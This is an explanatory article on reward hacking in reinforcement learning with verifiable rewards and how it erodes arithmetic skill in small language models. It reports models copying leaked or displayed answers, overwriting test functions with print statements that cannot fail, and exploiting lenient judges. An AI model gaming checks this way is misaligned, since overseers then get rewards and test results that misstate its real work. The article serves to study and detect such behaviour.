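# How reinforcement learning that rewards a shortcut can cost a language model its arithmetic

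## Arithmetic skill, reinforcement learning and forgetting

Language models learn some arithmetic during pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the program also rewards something easier than arithmetic, the model can gradually shift towards that and start getting sums wrong that it used to get right.

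*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion parameters, on chains of eight numbers to add and subtract. The program that checked the answers had a deliberate bug that made it accept both the right answer and the total obtained by ignoring the minus signs. The prompt displayed that second total as the answer from an earlier attempt. Within about five training steps, the share of correct answers fell from 0.64 to 0 because the model had stopped calculating and was copying the number from the prompt.

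Copying here is a shortcut, a way to earn the reward without doing the calculation the task's designer intended. Honest calculation, its opposite, means working out the answer from the numbers in the problem, whether or not the result is right. This was only a single run on a toy task, and it is hard to tell whether the arithmetic that produced the 0.64 is still somewhere in the network.

### What a model has when it can add

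A pretrained model does arithmetic partly from memory and partly by rule. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) finds signs of both in how the Qwen2.5 models multiply. The small models tended to do better on products that appear more often in C4, a large collection of web text, as one would expect if they had memorized the common ones. The larger models' mistakes clustered on problems with a carry, which are harder to compute. That looks more like a flawed procedure than memorization. The paper also tracks a "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. This horizon stagnated between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and grew steadily only at 32 and 72 billion.

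Accuracy on sums the model probably hasn't seen, such as long chains of random numbers, is better evidence of skill than accuracy on familiar ones. The half-billion-parameter model in the copying experiment, the weakest of its family, had patchy arithmetic even before the additional training.

Writing out the steps is part of arithmetic skill too. A language model produces its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token can draw on the ones before it. For 19 + 10 + 2, a model that writes 19 + 10 = 29 and then 29 + 2 = 31 only has to do one small addition at a time. In an early run with a plain instruction, the Qwen model tended to print its answer first. One response gave 41 as the answer, followed by an explanation that ended in 31. Accuracy with that prompt was 0.31 before training. The experimenter then switched to a prompt with worked examples that put the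 steps before the answer. With its weights unchanged, the untrained model now got nearly everything right, and the experimenter had to make the sums harder to leave room for improvement.

Measured accuracy therefore depends on the prompt and on how tokens are chosen, as well as on the model. On the harder sums, the same untrained model scored 0.69 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and 0.50 with sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, as reinforcement learning does.

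A model's measured accuracy also depends on how its final answers are extracted. *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument*, another LessWrong post about the same small model, compares three extraction rules on 500 responses to grade-school word problems. Taking the last number in the response agreed best with an independent language-model judge. A rule that checked only inside the answer tags requested in the prompt found 44 of the 140 correct answers, because the model often left the tags out. Under such a rule, a change in formatting can be mistaken for a change in arithmetic skill.

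### Policies, rollouts and rewards

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, which is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The probability of response y given prompt x is usually written π(y | x). A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training.

In the arithmetic experiments, a program checks each rollout's answer and typically awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that Lambert and colleagues introduced in 2024 in their work on the Tülu 3 models. The program can check for the wrong thing, so even a verifiable reward may go to wrong answers. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, while true accuracy is the share of answers that are arithmetically correct, regardless of reward.

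In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish proxy reward from true reward and give two reasons the two can differ. Sometimes the prompt gives the answer away, so a response can match the solution without solving the problem. Sometimes the scorer is faulty; in one of their setups, it accepted any negative number as the answer to a maths problem. The copying experiment had a faulty scorer and a prompt that displayed the number the scorer wrongly accepted.

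Arithmetic is a convenient place to see the rewarded score diverge from true accuracy, because a program can check each answer by redoing the calculation. *In open RLVR* rewarded the model only for using the requested answer tags. Compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. This was again a single run.

Both LessWrong experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced for training its DeepSeekMath model. For each prompt the policy produces a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's average:

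A_i = r_i − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

Take the sum 25 − 12 + 6, whose answer is 19, and a buggy checker that also accepts 43, the total without the minus sign. Four rollouts might go like this:

| Rollout | Answer | Correct? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 − 12 = 13, 13 + 6 = 19 | 19 | yes | 1 | +0.5 |
| 25 − 12 = 14, 14 + 6 = 20 | 20 | no | 0 | −0.5 |
| 25 − 12 = 13, 13 + 6 = 18 | 18 | no | 0 | −0.5 |
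| Copies the number in the prompt | 43 | no | 1 | +0.5 |

The average proxy reward is 0.5 and the true accuracy is 0.25. Training makes the rollouts with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and a clipping rule keeps any one update from going too far. The copied 43 gets the same advantage as the correct 19. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the steps aren't graded separately. The second rollout's correct step, 14 + 6 = 20, therefore becomes less likely along with the faulty subtraction before it. If all four rewards had been equal, every advantage would have been zero and the prompt would have contributed nothing to the update.

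The original formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains. This turns the ±0.5 in the table into ±1. The division gives extra weight to prompts where the rewards vary little. For example, a lone success among four goes from +0.75 to about +1.73. Some researchers drop the division because of this bias. According to the textbook, dropping it puts less weight on questions that the model nearly always fails, where a rare success may be worth learning from. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain difference.

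All of this moves the policy away from where it started, and KL divergence measures how far. One samples responses from the trained model, asks how much more likely each is under the trained model than under the original, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. With π₀ for the original model:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. Suppose the original model copied the number in the prompt 5% of the time and the trained model always does. The divergence is then log(1/0.05), or about 3.0 with natural logarithms. It would also be 3.0 if the response that went from 5% to certainty were a correct worked solution, because KL divergence measures how far the probabilities moved, not whether the change was an improvement.

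Standard GRPO subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the objective to keep the policy near its starting point, though Shen and colleagues leave the penalty out. The divergence is a weak warning sign, because it rose in much the same way in both models when Wang and colleagues trained one with a loophole available and the other without.

### The network that forgot its ones

Long before language models, researchers found that new training can wreck a neural network's existing arithmetic. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen reported an experiment with a network of 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. The inputs encoded two digits and an operation, and the outputs encoded the answer. They trained the network on the 17 "ones" facts, 1 + 1 through 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9, until it made no errors. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" facts and kept testing it on the ones.

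Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, report that accuracy on the ones dropped from 100% to 57% after a single run through the twos, and to 30% after two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that it fell to 20% within five learning trials and to 1% after five more. By the fifteenth trial, the network could not answer any of the original set correctly.

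People forget more gradually than these networks, which is why McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic. Catastrophic forgetting now means a large loss of earlier learning caused by training on something new. French traces it to the single set of shared weights that also lets such networks generalise. The network uses the same weights to answer 1 + 7 and 2 + 7, so adjusting them for the twos disturbs its answers to the ones. van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that a network which forgets one task while learning another can learn both if the examples are interleaved, so lack of capacity is not the cause. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned its addition facts when it was trained on all of them in random order.

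Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network with 16 problems in each set, and it also forgot the ones. After five passes through the twos, it answered an average of 2.8 of the 16 ones problems correctly. They later retrained it on the ones mixed with a set of threes it had never seen, and its accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes. That rise alone is weak evidence that the network had retained the ones, because its performance on the threes was similar over the first five passes. But over the first 25, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, and a network trained on both sets from scratch showed no such difference. The weights had therefore kept some trace of the ones even when nearly every answer to them was wrong. French notes, however, that later work found deeper forgetting.

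McCloskey and Cohen chose what their network practised, whereas the copying model, like any policy under reinforcement learning, generates its own practice material. Its effective training data therefore shift as it changes, even if the prompts stay fixed. Shen and colleagues call the resulting erosion endogenous forgetting. A policy that drifts slowly may lose and regain the ability to solve particular problems, but if it moves far enough, it stops producing correct rollouts for a problem altogether. Training then has no success to reinforce, so it does not bring the ability back. The weights might still support the calculation even though the model no longer samples correct answers.

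### Lost or unused

A skill is lost if the model can no longer show it with any reasonable prompt or sampling method, or after brief retraining. It is unused if the model still has it but no longer applies it by default.

A fall in accuracy fits both, and a line of algebra shows why. Let h be the share of responses that take the shortcut, c the accuracy of the model when it calculates honestly, and s the accuracy of the shortcut's answers. Then

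true accuracy = (1 − h) · c + h · s

At the start of the copying run, h was 0, so the measured accuracy of 0.64 was c. By the end, h was 1, which removes the term containing c, and s was 0 because the copied number was wrong. True accuracy is therefore 0 whether the model could still get 64% of the sums right by calculating or could no longer get any right.

Testing a model without the hint also doesn't show whether it has lost its mathematical ability. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts that leaked the answers, and it failed when they removed or replaced the leaked answer. A model with no mathematical ability left would fail this way, but so would one that could still solve the problem but had stopped writing the kind of working that solves it.

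To tell the two apart, researchers have to get the model to calculate again by changing the prompt, drawing many samples or retraining it briefly. The definition of a lost skill specifies "brief" retraining because, with enough retraining, even a network that never had the skill would acquire it. Relearning counts as evidence only if it is faster than learning something new of the same difficulty. Hetherington and Seidenberg's experiment used the threes for this comparison.

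## How a rewarded shortcut displaces calculation

The copying model stopped calculating within about five training steps. A toy model with three strategies makes a similar switch and is small enough to work through by hand. On each rollout, the policy calculates honestly, takes the shortcut, or fails, for example by rambling without reaching an answer. Honest calculation gets 80% of the sums right, so it earns 0.8 on average, while the shortcut always earns 1 and failure always earns 0. The research group Geodesic used this setup, with the same 80% success rate, to study how a policy's starting point affects what it learns.

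### The update for three strategies

Each strategy i has a logit θ_i, a number that training can raise or lower. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j)

The policy's mean reward is r̄ = Σ_j p_j r_j, where r_j is the average reward of strategy j. Training moves each logit in proportion to its effect on the mean reward. Raising θ_i slightly raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_j at the rate p_i p_j. Weighting these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

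change in θ_i ∝ p_i(1 − p_i) r_i − Σ_{j≠i} p_i p_j r_j = p_i (r_i − r̄)

The difference r_i − r̄ is the strategy's average advantage, measured against the mean reward of the whole policy rather than of one group of rollouts. The update includes the factor p_i because training can only reinforce what the policy samples. The table shows the update at two points in a run.

| Strategy | Reward | Early: probability | Early: change in logit | No failures left: probability | No failures left: change in logit |
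|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest calculation | 0.8 | 0.60 | +0.162 | 0.95 | −0.0095 |
| Shortcut | 1.0 | 0.05 | +0.0235 | 0.05 | +0.0095 |
| Failure | 0 | 0.35 | −0.1855 | 0 | 0 |

Early on, the mean reward is 0.53. The shortcut's reward is 0.47 above the mean and calculation's is 0.27 above it, but calculation is twelve times as common, so its logit rises about seven times as fast. The shortcut becomes slightly less likely for a while because the three probabilities must add up to 1. Proxy reward and true accuracy both rise during this period, so the run looks healthy.

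With no failures left, the mean reward is 0.81. Calculation still averages 0.8, which is now below the mean, so its logit falls. This happens whenever the mean reward exceeds calculation's own success rate, even if calculation works as well as before. With these rewards, the mean exceeds that rate when the shortcut is more than four times as common as failure. A shortcut that appears in 5% of rollouts is enough once failures drop below 1.25%.

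Calculation's lead over the shortcut starts to shrink before the mean reward, r̄, reaches 0.8. The lead grows only while calculation's probability divided by the shortcut's is above (1 − r̄)/(0.8 − r̄). At a mean reward of 0.53, calculation has to be about 1.7 times as common as the shortcut for its lead to grow. At 0.75 it has to be five times as common, and at 0.8 the lead shrinks however large it is.

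The takeover itself begins slowly. If c is calculation's success rate and no failures are left, the shortcut's probability s grows in proportion to

(1 − c) · s²(1 − s)²

Because of the square, a shortcut that starts at 1% of rollouts takes more than four times as long to reach half of them as one that starts at 5%. The factor 1 − c is the extra reward for taking the shortcut, so a model that got 98% of its sums right would take ten times as long to switch as one that got 80% right.

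This may partly explain why the copying run collapsed so quickly. The untrained model's sampled accuracy was only 0.50, so copying could raise its reward far more. High accuracy protects a model less under versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation, because the division magnifies small differences in reward.

### Starting probabilities and luck

If the policy starts out equally likely to calculate and to take the shortcut, calculation never becomes the more likely of the two. If each starts at 0.10 and failure at 0.80, the mean reward is 0.18, and the updates are +0.062 for calculation and +0.082 for the shortcut. In Geodesic's plots, a policy with equal starting probabilities moves toward the shortcut. When the shortcut starts out rarer, the policy learns calculation first and the shortcut later. Without sampling noise, the policy in this model always ends up with the highest-reward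 strategy if training goes on long enough, so the starting probabilities affect how long calculation lasts but not whether the shortcut eventually replaces it.

When two strategies earn the same reward, their advantages are equal, so the more common one gets the larger update. Geodesic proves that the more common strategy's lead keeps growing as long as some worse strategy remains. If a model that mostly calculated never made arithmetic mistakes, calculation and the shortcut would both earn a reward of 1, and the model would go on calculating.

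Real training estimates each update from a limited number of rollouts. When Geodesic simulated this with small groups and large steps, runs from the same starting point diverged widely. From some starting points, the noise-free policy had not switched to the shortcut by the end of the run, but some of the noisy runs had, because they happened to sample it in the first few steps. A single run like the copying experiment can therefore show that a shortcut can take over, but it is a poor guide to how often or how soon that would happen.

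Geodesic offers the model as an aid to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way. The model's exact paths depend on each strategy having its own logit. But a language model's strategies share weights, so reinforcing one can also make another more or less likely.

### When reward rises and accuracy falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) allows for shared weights. It considers any policy whose parameters follow the exact gradient of the reward, the direction that raises the reward fastest. The checker never changes, and it accepts every correct answer as well as some wrong ones. Acceptance, p, is the probability that the checker accepts one of the policy's responses, and the hacked share, q, is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. The proxy reward is p, and the true accuracy is p(1 − q).

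Suppose acceptance rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while the hacked share rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The reward is up by ten points, but true accuracy has fallen from 0.54 to 0.49. In terms of rates of change,

change in accuracy = (1 − q) · (change in p) − p · (change in q)

Correct answers increase with the acceptance rate p but decrease with the hacked share q. Accuracy therefore falls when p · (change in q) exceeds (1 − q) · (change in p). Moya and colleagues prove that training produces a later policy with higher reward and lower accuracy than an earlier one exactly when this inequality holds at some point along the way.

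To find out what makes the hacked share grow, they divide all responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, a vector s gives the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. The log odds of an accepted response being wrong then change at the rate

p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

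Moya and colleagues call the right-hand term in the brackets hack bias. It comes from the accepted errors' contribution to the gradient, which is proportional to their share of the accepted responses. The term is never negative, and it grows with q if the vectors stay the same, so reinforcing accepted errors can make them increasingly common.

The left-hand term is correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the parameter change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. That could happen if correct responses tended to be shorter than rejected ones and copied answers were shorter still. Reinforcing correct answers would then push the model towards brevity and so towards copying. Negative leakage works against the hack bias and, if large enough, shrinks the hacked share.

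The three-strategy model shows how the balance between hack bias and leakage can shift. If the shortcut's answers are always wrong, the hack bias is 2q, and the leakage is minus the fraction of rejected responses that are outright failures rather than slips in honest working. Early in the table's run, the checker rejects 47% of all responses, including the 35% that are failures. The leakage is about −0.74 and the hack bias is only 0.19, so the hacked share falls. Once no failures are left, every rejected response is a slip in honest working, so the leakage is zero. The hack bias is 0.12, and the hacked share grows. Penalising rejected responses mostly suppresses failure early on, but later it suppresses calculation, which is then the only strategy that still gets rejected.

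The result describes the policy at one moment. All the vectors change during training, so the hacked share may grow for a while and then stop. But the reward depends only on p, so it does nothing to correct the hacked share. Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can determine from the training record alone whether the accepted answers include errors, since the record would look the same if they were all correct. When they trained a language model, its reward rose while its correctness fell.

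### A shortcut has to turn up first

Because the update includes the factor p_i, a strategy the policy never samples gets no reinforcement, however high its reward would be. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but a sufficiently rare strategy may not appear in a few thousand rollouts.

The research group EleutherAI saw something similar when it tried to produce reward hacking on purpose. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. The Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects that these models don't readily generalize a tendency to exploit from one problem to others. A simpler explanation would be that the models rarely try exploits unprompted, since telling them to look for exploits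 makes them try more often. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the role of sampling more directly. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with integer answers, with the only reward coming from another language model acting as judge. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before training, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses matched any of 14 such patterns. In control runs that started without extra exposure to the patterns, the policy exploited none of them within 300 training steps.

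Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning, at doses from 0.3% to 4% of the examples. Before starting reinforcement learning, they worked out each pattern's exposure:

exposure = responses per step × probability that the policy produces the pattern × probability that the judge accepts it

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about three rewarded responses per step. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's error rate would have been right in 6 of the 12, and predictions based only on how often the policy produced each pattern would have been right in 2. In six further runs with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8%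 of the fine-tuning data, the policy again started with the higher-exposure pattern each time.

Exploitation also began sooner at higher exposure, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. The three-strategy model behaves similarly for rare shortcuts, because a rare shortcut's probability grows at a rate proportional to its square. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps.

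Problem difficulty also mattered. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the starting policy. In 7 pairs the policy exploited the judge only in the run with hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse. Their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if the judge accepts one of eight rollouts, that rollout gets an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge accepts six, each gets about 0.54. On hard problems, a shortcut may produce the only accepted answer in its group and so receive the larger advantage.

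Exposure measured before training predicts only the first pattern to take hold. After that, a pattern becomes more common on average if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's responses overall. This is the same comparison with the mean that came to work against honest calculation in the table. In three runs, a pattern that fooled the judge more reliably later replaced the first one. In another run, the more reliable pattern had already disappeared from the policy's responses, and the first pattern remained.

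This suggests why copying took over so quickly in the arithmetic experiment. Repeating a number from the prompt is easy for a language model, so rewarded copies were likely to turn up early. If the flaw were instead a checker that accepts any answer ending in a particular unusual string, the model would have to produce that string by chance, and training might end before it did.

Predicting when a shortcut will take over is harder than predicting which one will. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding tasks and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited the checker. A policy that exploited the checker more often before training sometimes reached onset later than one that rarely exploited it. Onset also varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem,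 and between repeats of the same run. Lyu and colleagues kept those settings fixed and compared patterns competing within a run, so their findings are consistent with these.

Like the three-strategy model, Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks three behaviours for every prompt (correct, hacking and other), but it learns from real runs how strongly each batch of rollouts shifts their probabilities, including how results on one prompt affect behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict eight unseen training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3%. The median of five real runs of each set-up had an error of 23.5%, which shows how much repeats vary. The predicted and actual orders of the eight set-ups had a correlation of 0.85.

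In their experiments, hacking also began earlier with more rollouts per prompt, perhaps because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made the hacking worse. Under the three-strategy model, one possible reason is that solving problems honestly earns less reward once the hard ones arrive.

### Retreat and return

A model can also start using a shortcut, stop, and later return to it. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. A solution received a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt didn't suggest this.

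From the first step, the models rewrote the tests in many rollouts, but most of these rewrites earned no reward because the new tests still checked the code's output and the models' code failed them. After about ten steps, the models had largely stopped rewriting tests and were trying to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. This soon became the dominant strategy. Both models went through this sequence with all five random seeds.

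Under the update rule, training suppressed the early rewrites because they received less than the mean reward. The print version was rewarded nearly every time, so its reward was far above the mean. The three-strategy model does not capture this reversal because it uses a fixed success rate for the shortcut.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to rewriting tests because honest solutions earned so little reward. When trained on easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them honestly for the whole run, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, still returned to rewriting tests. Wu and Tang then repeated the experiment on the easier problems, limiting how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, with caps from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to rewriting tests.

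The cap is better evidence than the easier problems because it reduces only the reinforcement for honest work and leaves the problems unchanged. Easier problems change many things, including what the model writes and how often its code runs. Wu and Tang also suggest that the period of honest attempts taught the models what a passing output looks like, which led them to the better exploit. That is less certain, because the print version may have been rare at first and taken 25 steps to build up.

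The arithmetic equivalent of a hard programming problem is a sum the model usually gets wrong. By this account, a model is most likely to stop calculating on the sums where it has the most to learn. But nobody has run the capped experiment on arithmetic, and a model that copies a displayed answer doesn't need a second attempt to find a version of the shortcut that works.

### From toy models to measured pressures

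Geodesic's three strategies and Moya and colleagues' groups of responses divide up a policy's behaviour for analysis. In a real run, several pressures may act on the same behaviour at once, and it is hard to tell from a rising curve which is responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition. This framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research reports that it works across several training pipelines and models.

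The share of rollouts that take a shortcut is a trait rate that such a framework could track. Arguments about why training favours one trait over another have mostly been qualitative, and Apollo Research wants measurements that could test them. The three-strategy update multiplies the pressure from the shortcut's higher reward by the pressure from its being more common to begin with, so for a model that stops calculating, it would be useful to compare the two.

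None of this explains why a language model would lose the ability to calculate. The three-strategy model keeps calculation's success rate at 0.8 even when 99% of rollouts use the shortcut, so raising calculation's logit again would restore the old accuracy. Moya and colleagues' equations track correct responses as a whole, so they don't distinguish a language model that calculates less often from one that calculates worse, and neither do the three behaviours in Deng and colleagues' simulator. All three explain why a language model stops using calculation. It would lose the ability only if the updates also damaged the weights that carry out calculation, and none of the three represents those weights separately.

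## Experiments in which arithmetic accuracy fell

Accuracy can fall during reinforcement learning even when the checker makes no mistakes. Before the copying run, the same experimenter had trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on easier left-to-right sums, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy dropped from 0.31 to 0.16, and the responses got shorter.

The prompt in that run was the plain instruction that led the model to print its answer before any working. Working that follows the answer cannot change it, so it doesn't affect the reward. The experimenter concluded that training had removed the working and left only the guess. This explains the shorter responses better than it explains the fall in accuracy. The proxy reward was true accuracy, so updates that followed it exactly would have raised accuracy. Perhaps the updates were too noisy or too large, or the test used greedy answers while training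 rewarded sampled ones.

After the switch to worked examples and harder sums, training the same model by the same method with the correct checker raised greedy accuracy from 0.69 to 0.84 and sampled accuracy from 0.50 to 0.89. The copying run came after these fixes, so a broken training set-up is unlikely to explain its collapse.

### Copying a displayed answer

At first the experimenter added only the bug in the checker, and the model never happened to give the wrong total that the checker accepted. The experimenter then made three changes at once, displaying the wrong total in the prompt, including a worked example that copied such a number, and lengthening the sums to eight terms so that honest calculation would fail more often. Accuracy fell only after these changes, from 0.64 to 0 in about five steps. By the end, the responses contained only the answer line.

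Because the three changes were made together, the run doesn't show how much each one contributed. The worked example is the most problematic, since it presents copying as an acceptable way to respond. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of methods for preventing reward hacking, warns against experiments that hint at a wrong answer, because the model may be confused about what the prompt asks for. The untrained model does not seem to have been confused. Given the same kind of prompt, it had a measured copying rate of 0 and got 64% of the sums right. Training made copying the preferred response, although the example may have made copying easier to find.

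The experimenter next tried to provoke a better disguised shortcut. The checker kept its bug, but a response now had to contain at least four lines with an equals sign, whether or not the steps were right, so copying the displayed number alone earned no reward. The easiest remaining shortcut was to write some plausible steps and finish with the displayed number, but the model did not learn to do this. The share of responses exploiting the bug stayed at zero apart from one reading of 0.06, and true accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

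The experimenter attributes this result to the model never sampling fake working that ended in the displayed number. The reading of 0.06 suggests that a few responses did end in that number, perhaps by accident, since a model that overlooks every minus sign gets the same total. The small potential gain from the shortcut may also have mattered. When honest calculation already succeeds 80 or 90% of the time, the three-strategy model predicts that the shortcut will take over slowly, and the run may have ended before this became visible.

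Either way, accuracy improved with the bug still there. The comparison with the copying run is imperfect, because accuracy started at 0.78 in one and 0.64 in the other, and each is a single run on a toy task. The experimenter did not test the copying model without the displayed number or retrain it with a correct checker. The experimenter did measure how far training moved the weights, but in the run with the correct checker.

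### Paying only for the format

Unlike the copying run, which rewarded a particular wrong answer, the format-only run gave the same reward whatever the answer, yet accuracy still collapsed. The model was again Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It trained on 100 grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset, with eight rollouts per problem and at most 512 tokens per response. The prompt asked for step-by-step working and a final answer inside tags, and the reward depended only on the tags.

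The experimenter also trained the model for accuracy alone and for a weighted mix of the two, with 0.7 of the reward for accuracy and 0.3 for format. A test on 50 other problems every 20 steps gave these results:

| Reward | Measure | Start | Step 20 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | Use of the tags | 0.438 | 0.968 | 1.000 |
| Format only | Accuracy | 0.228 | 0.060 | 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | Use of the tags | 0.390 | 0.155 | 0.062 |
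| Accuracy only | Accuracy | 0.258 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| Both | Use of the tags | 0.390 | 0.645 | 0.838 |
| Both | Accuracy | 0.258 | 0.223 | 0.325 |

Accuracy is the share of responses whose last number is correct. This extraction rule agreed best with the independent judge, and it does not rely on tags, so missing tags cannot explain the fall. Measurement noise is also unlikely to explain it. The untrained model scored 0.228 in one test and 0.258 in another on different hardware, and the fall to 0.025 is several times larger than that difference.

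Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps, while the model was learning to use the tags. By step 40, 99.8% of responses used them. Rewards were then equal within nearly every group of rollouts, which left little training signal. Accuracy stayed between 0.025 and 0.040 for the rest of the run, and nothing in the reward favored raising it.

A reward that ignores the answer could still favour wrong answers indirectly, if responses with long working were more likely to omit the tags or to hit the 512-token limit before reaching them. Training would then favour short responses, and a model this small needs to write out its working to answer correctly. This would closely resemble the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe.

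In the accuracy-only run, use of the tags fell from 0.390 to 0.062. The model could presumably still write a pair of tags, but it stopped doing so because they earned no reward. The format-only model's arithmetic accuracy may have fallen for the same reason, although arithmetic is much harder than writing tags and so may be easier to damage.

Both scores rose under the combined reward, and accuracy ended almost as high as when it was the only thing rewarded. The experimenter had expected the model to learn the easier half of the reward at the expense of the other. Accuracy did dip at first, from 0.258 to 0.223 at step 20, while use of the tags was rising fastest, but a dip that small could be noise.

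One of the follow-up runs is more likely to be a case where arithmetic got worse. It rewarded the model when the last number in its response was right. Sampled accuracy rose from 0.265 to 0.325, but on 50 test problems with greedy decoding, the language-model judge scored the trained model at 0.320 and the untrained model at 0.460. The experimenter read the responses that had gone from right to wrong and found that the trained model still worked step by step. Most of the new errors were slips, such as a wrong addition or multiplication or a forgotten percentage.

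Here the model did calculate and made more mistakes, whereas a copying model makes no such slips because it doesn't calculate. However, the gap is only seven problems out of 50, from one run, and could easily be due to chance. The experimenter suggests that training on sampled responses can improve the average response without preventing the single most likely one from getting worse.

### An answer disguised as a problem number

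A shortcut that gives the right answer can also replace calculation without lowering the score. Wang and colleagues put the correct answer in front of each maths problem, where it looked like the problem's number in a list. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 such problems, most harder than plain sums, and instructed the model to solve each problem itself, without cheating. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the other rollouts for the same prompt.

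The checker accepted only correct answers, so a model that copied the leaked number had perfect true accuracy during training. The failure appeared only when Wang and colleagues removed the number or replaced it with a wrong one. A model given a wrong number may fail simply because it copied that number, but the model also failed when there was no number to copy.

The copying model scored lower than a second model trained on the same task without the leak. The second model had practised the problems during training, so it was probably better at them than the untrained Qwen model. The copying model's lower score could therefore mean that it lost an ability it once had, or that it never gained the ability the second model learned. Testing the untrained model on the same prompts would help show which happened.

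The copying model could evidently still subtract, though two hand-picked responses are little evidence of how often it did so correctly. In a problem about a knight earning carrots on a chessboard, it worked out that 128 carrots earned minus 126 paid leaves 2, then switched its answer to 0, the number at the front of the prompt. Another problem was to find how many irregular triangles have their corners at the corners of a cube. The leaked answer was 24. Without it, the model counted 56 triangles in all, subtracted 8 regular ones and answered 48. The subtraction is right, but the model had misunderstood which triangles to exclude.

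When Wang and colleagues trained models with the checker that accepted any negative number, the models often still wrote out their working and then added a minus sign to the final answer. One response correctly multiplied 57,600 by 2 to get 115,200, then answered −115,200. The rest of its reasoning was wrong, so the answer would have been incorrect even without the minus sign. Still, a model that always added the minus sign would have a true accuracy of zero on problems with positive answers, however well it calculated. Rescoring its answers with the minus signs removed would be a simple way to test how well it could still solve the problems.

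Some shortcuts require arithmetic. In a further experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 in place of 12. The model took longer to exploit hints that needed more steps, but its reward approached 1 in every version. A model that uses such hints regularly practises small calculations, though not the ones the problem asks for, so its arithmetic might decline less than that of a model that copies a finished number. Wang and colleagues were studying how to detect the shortcut and did not measure this.

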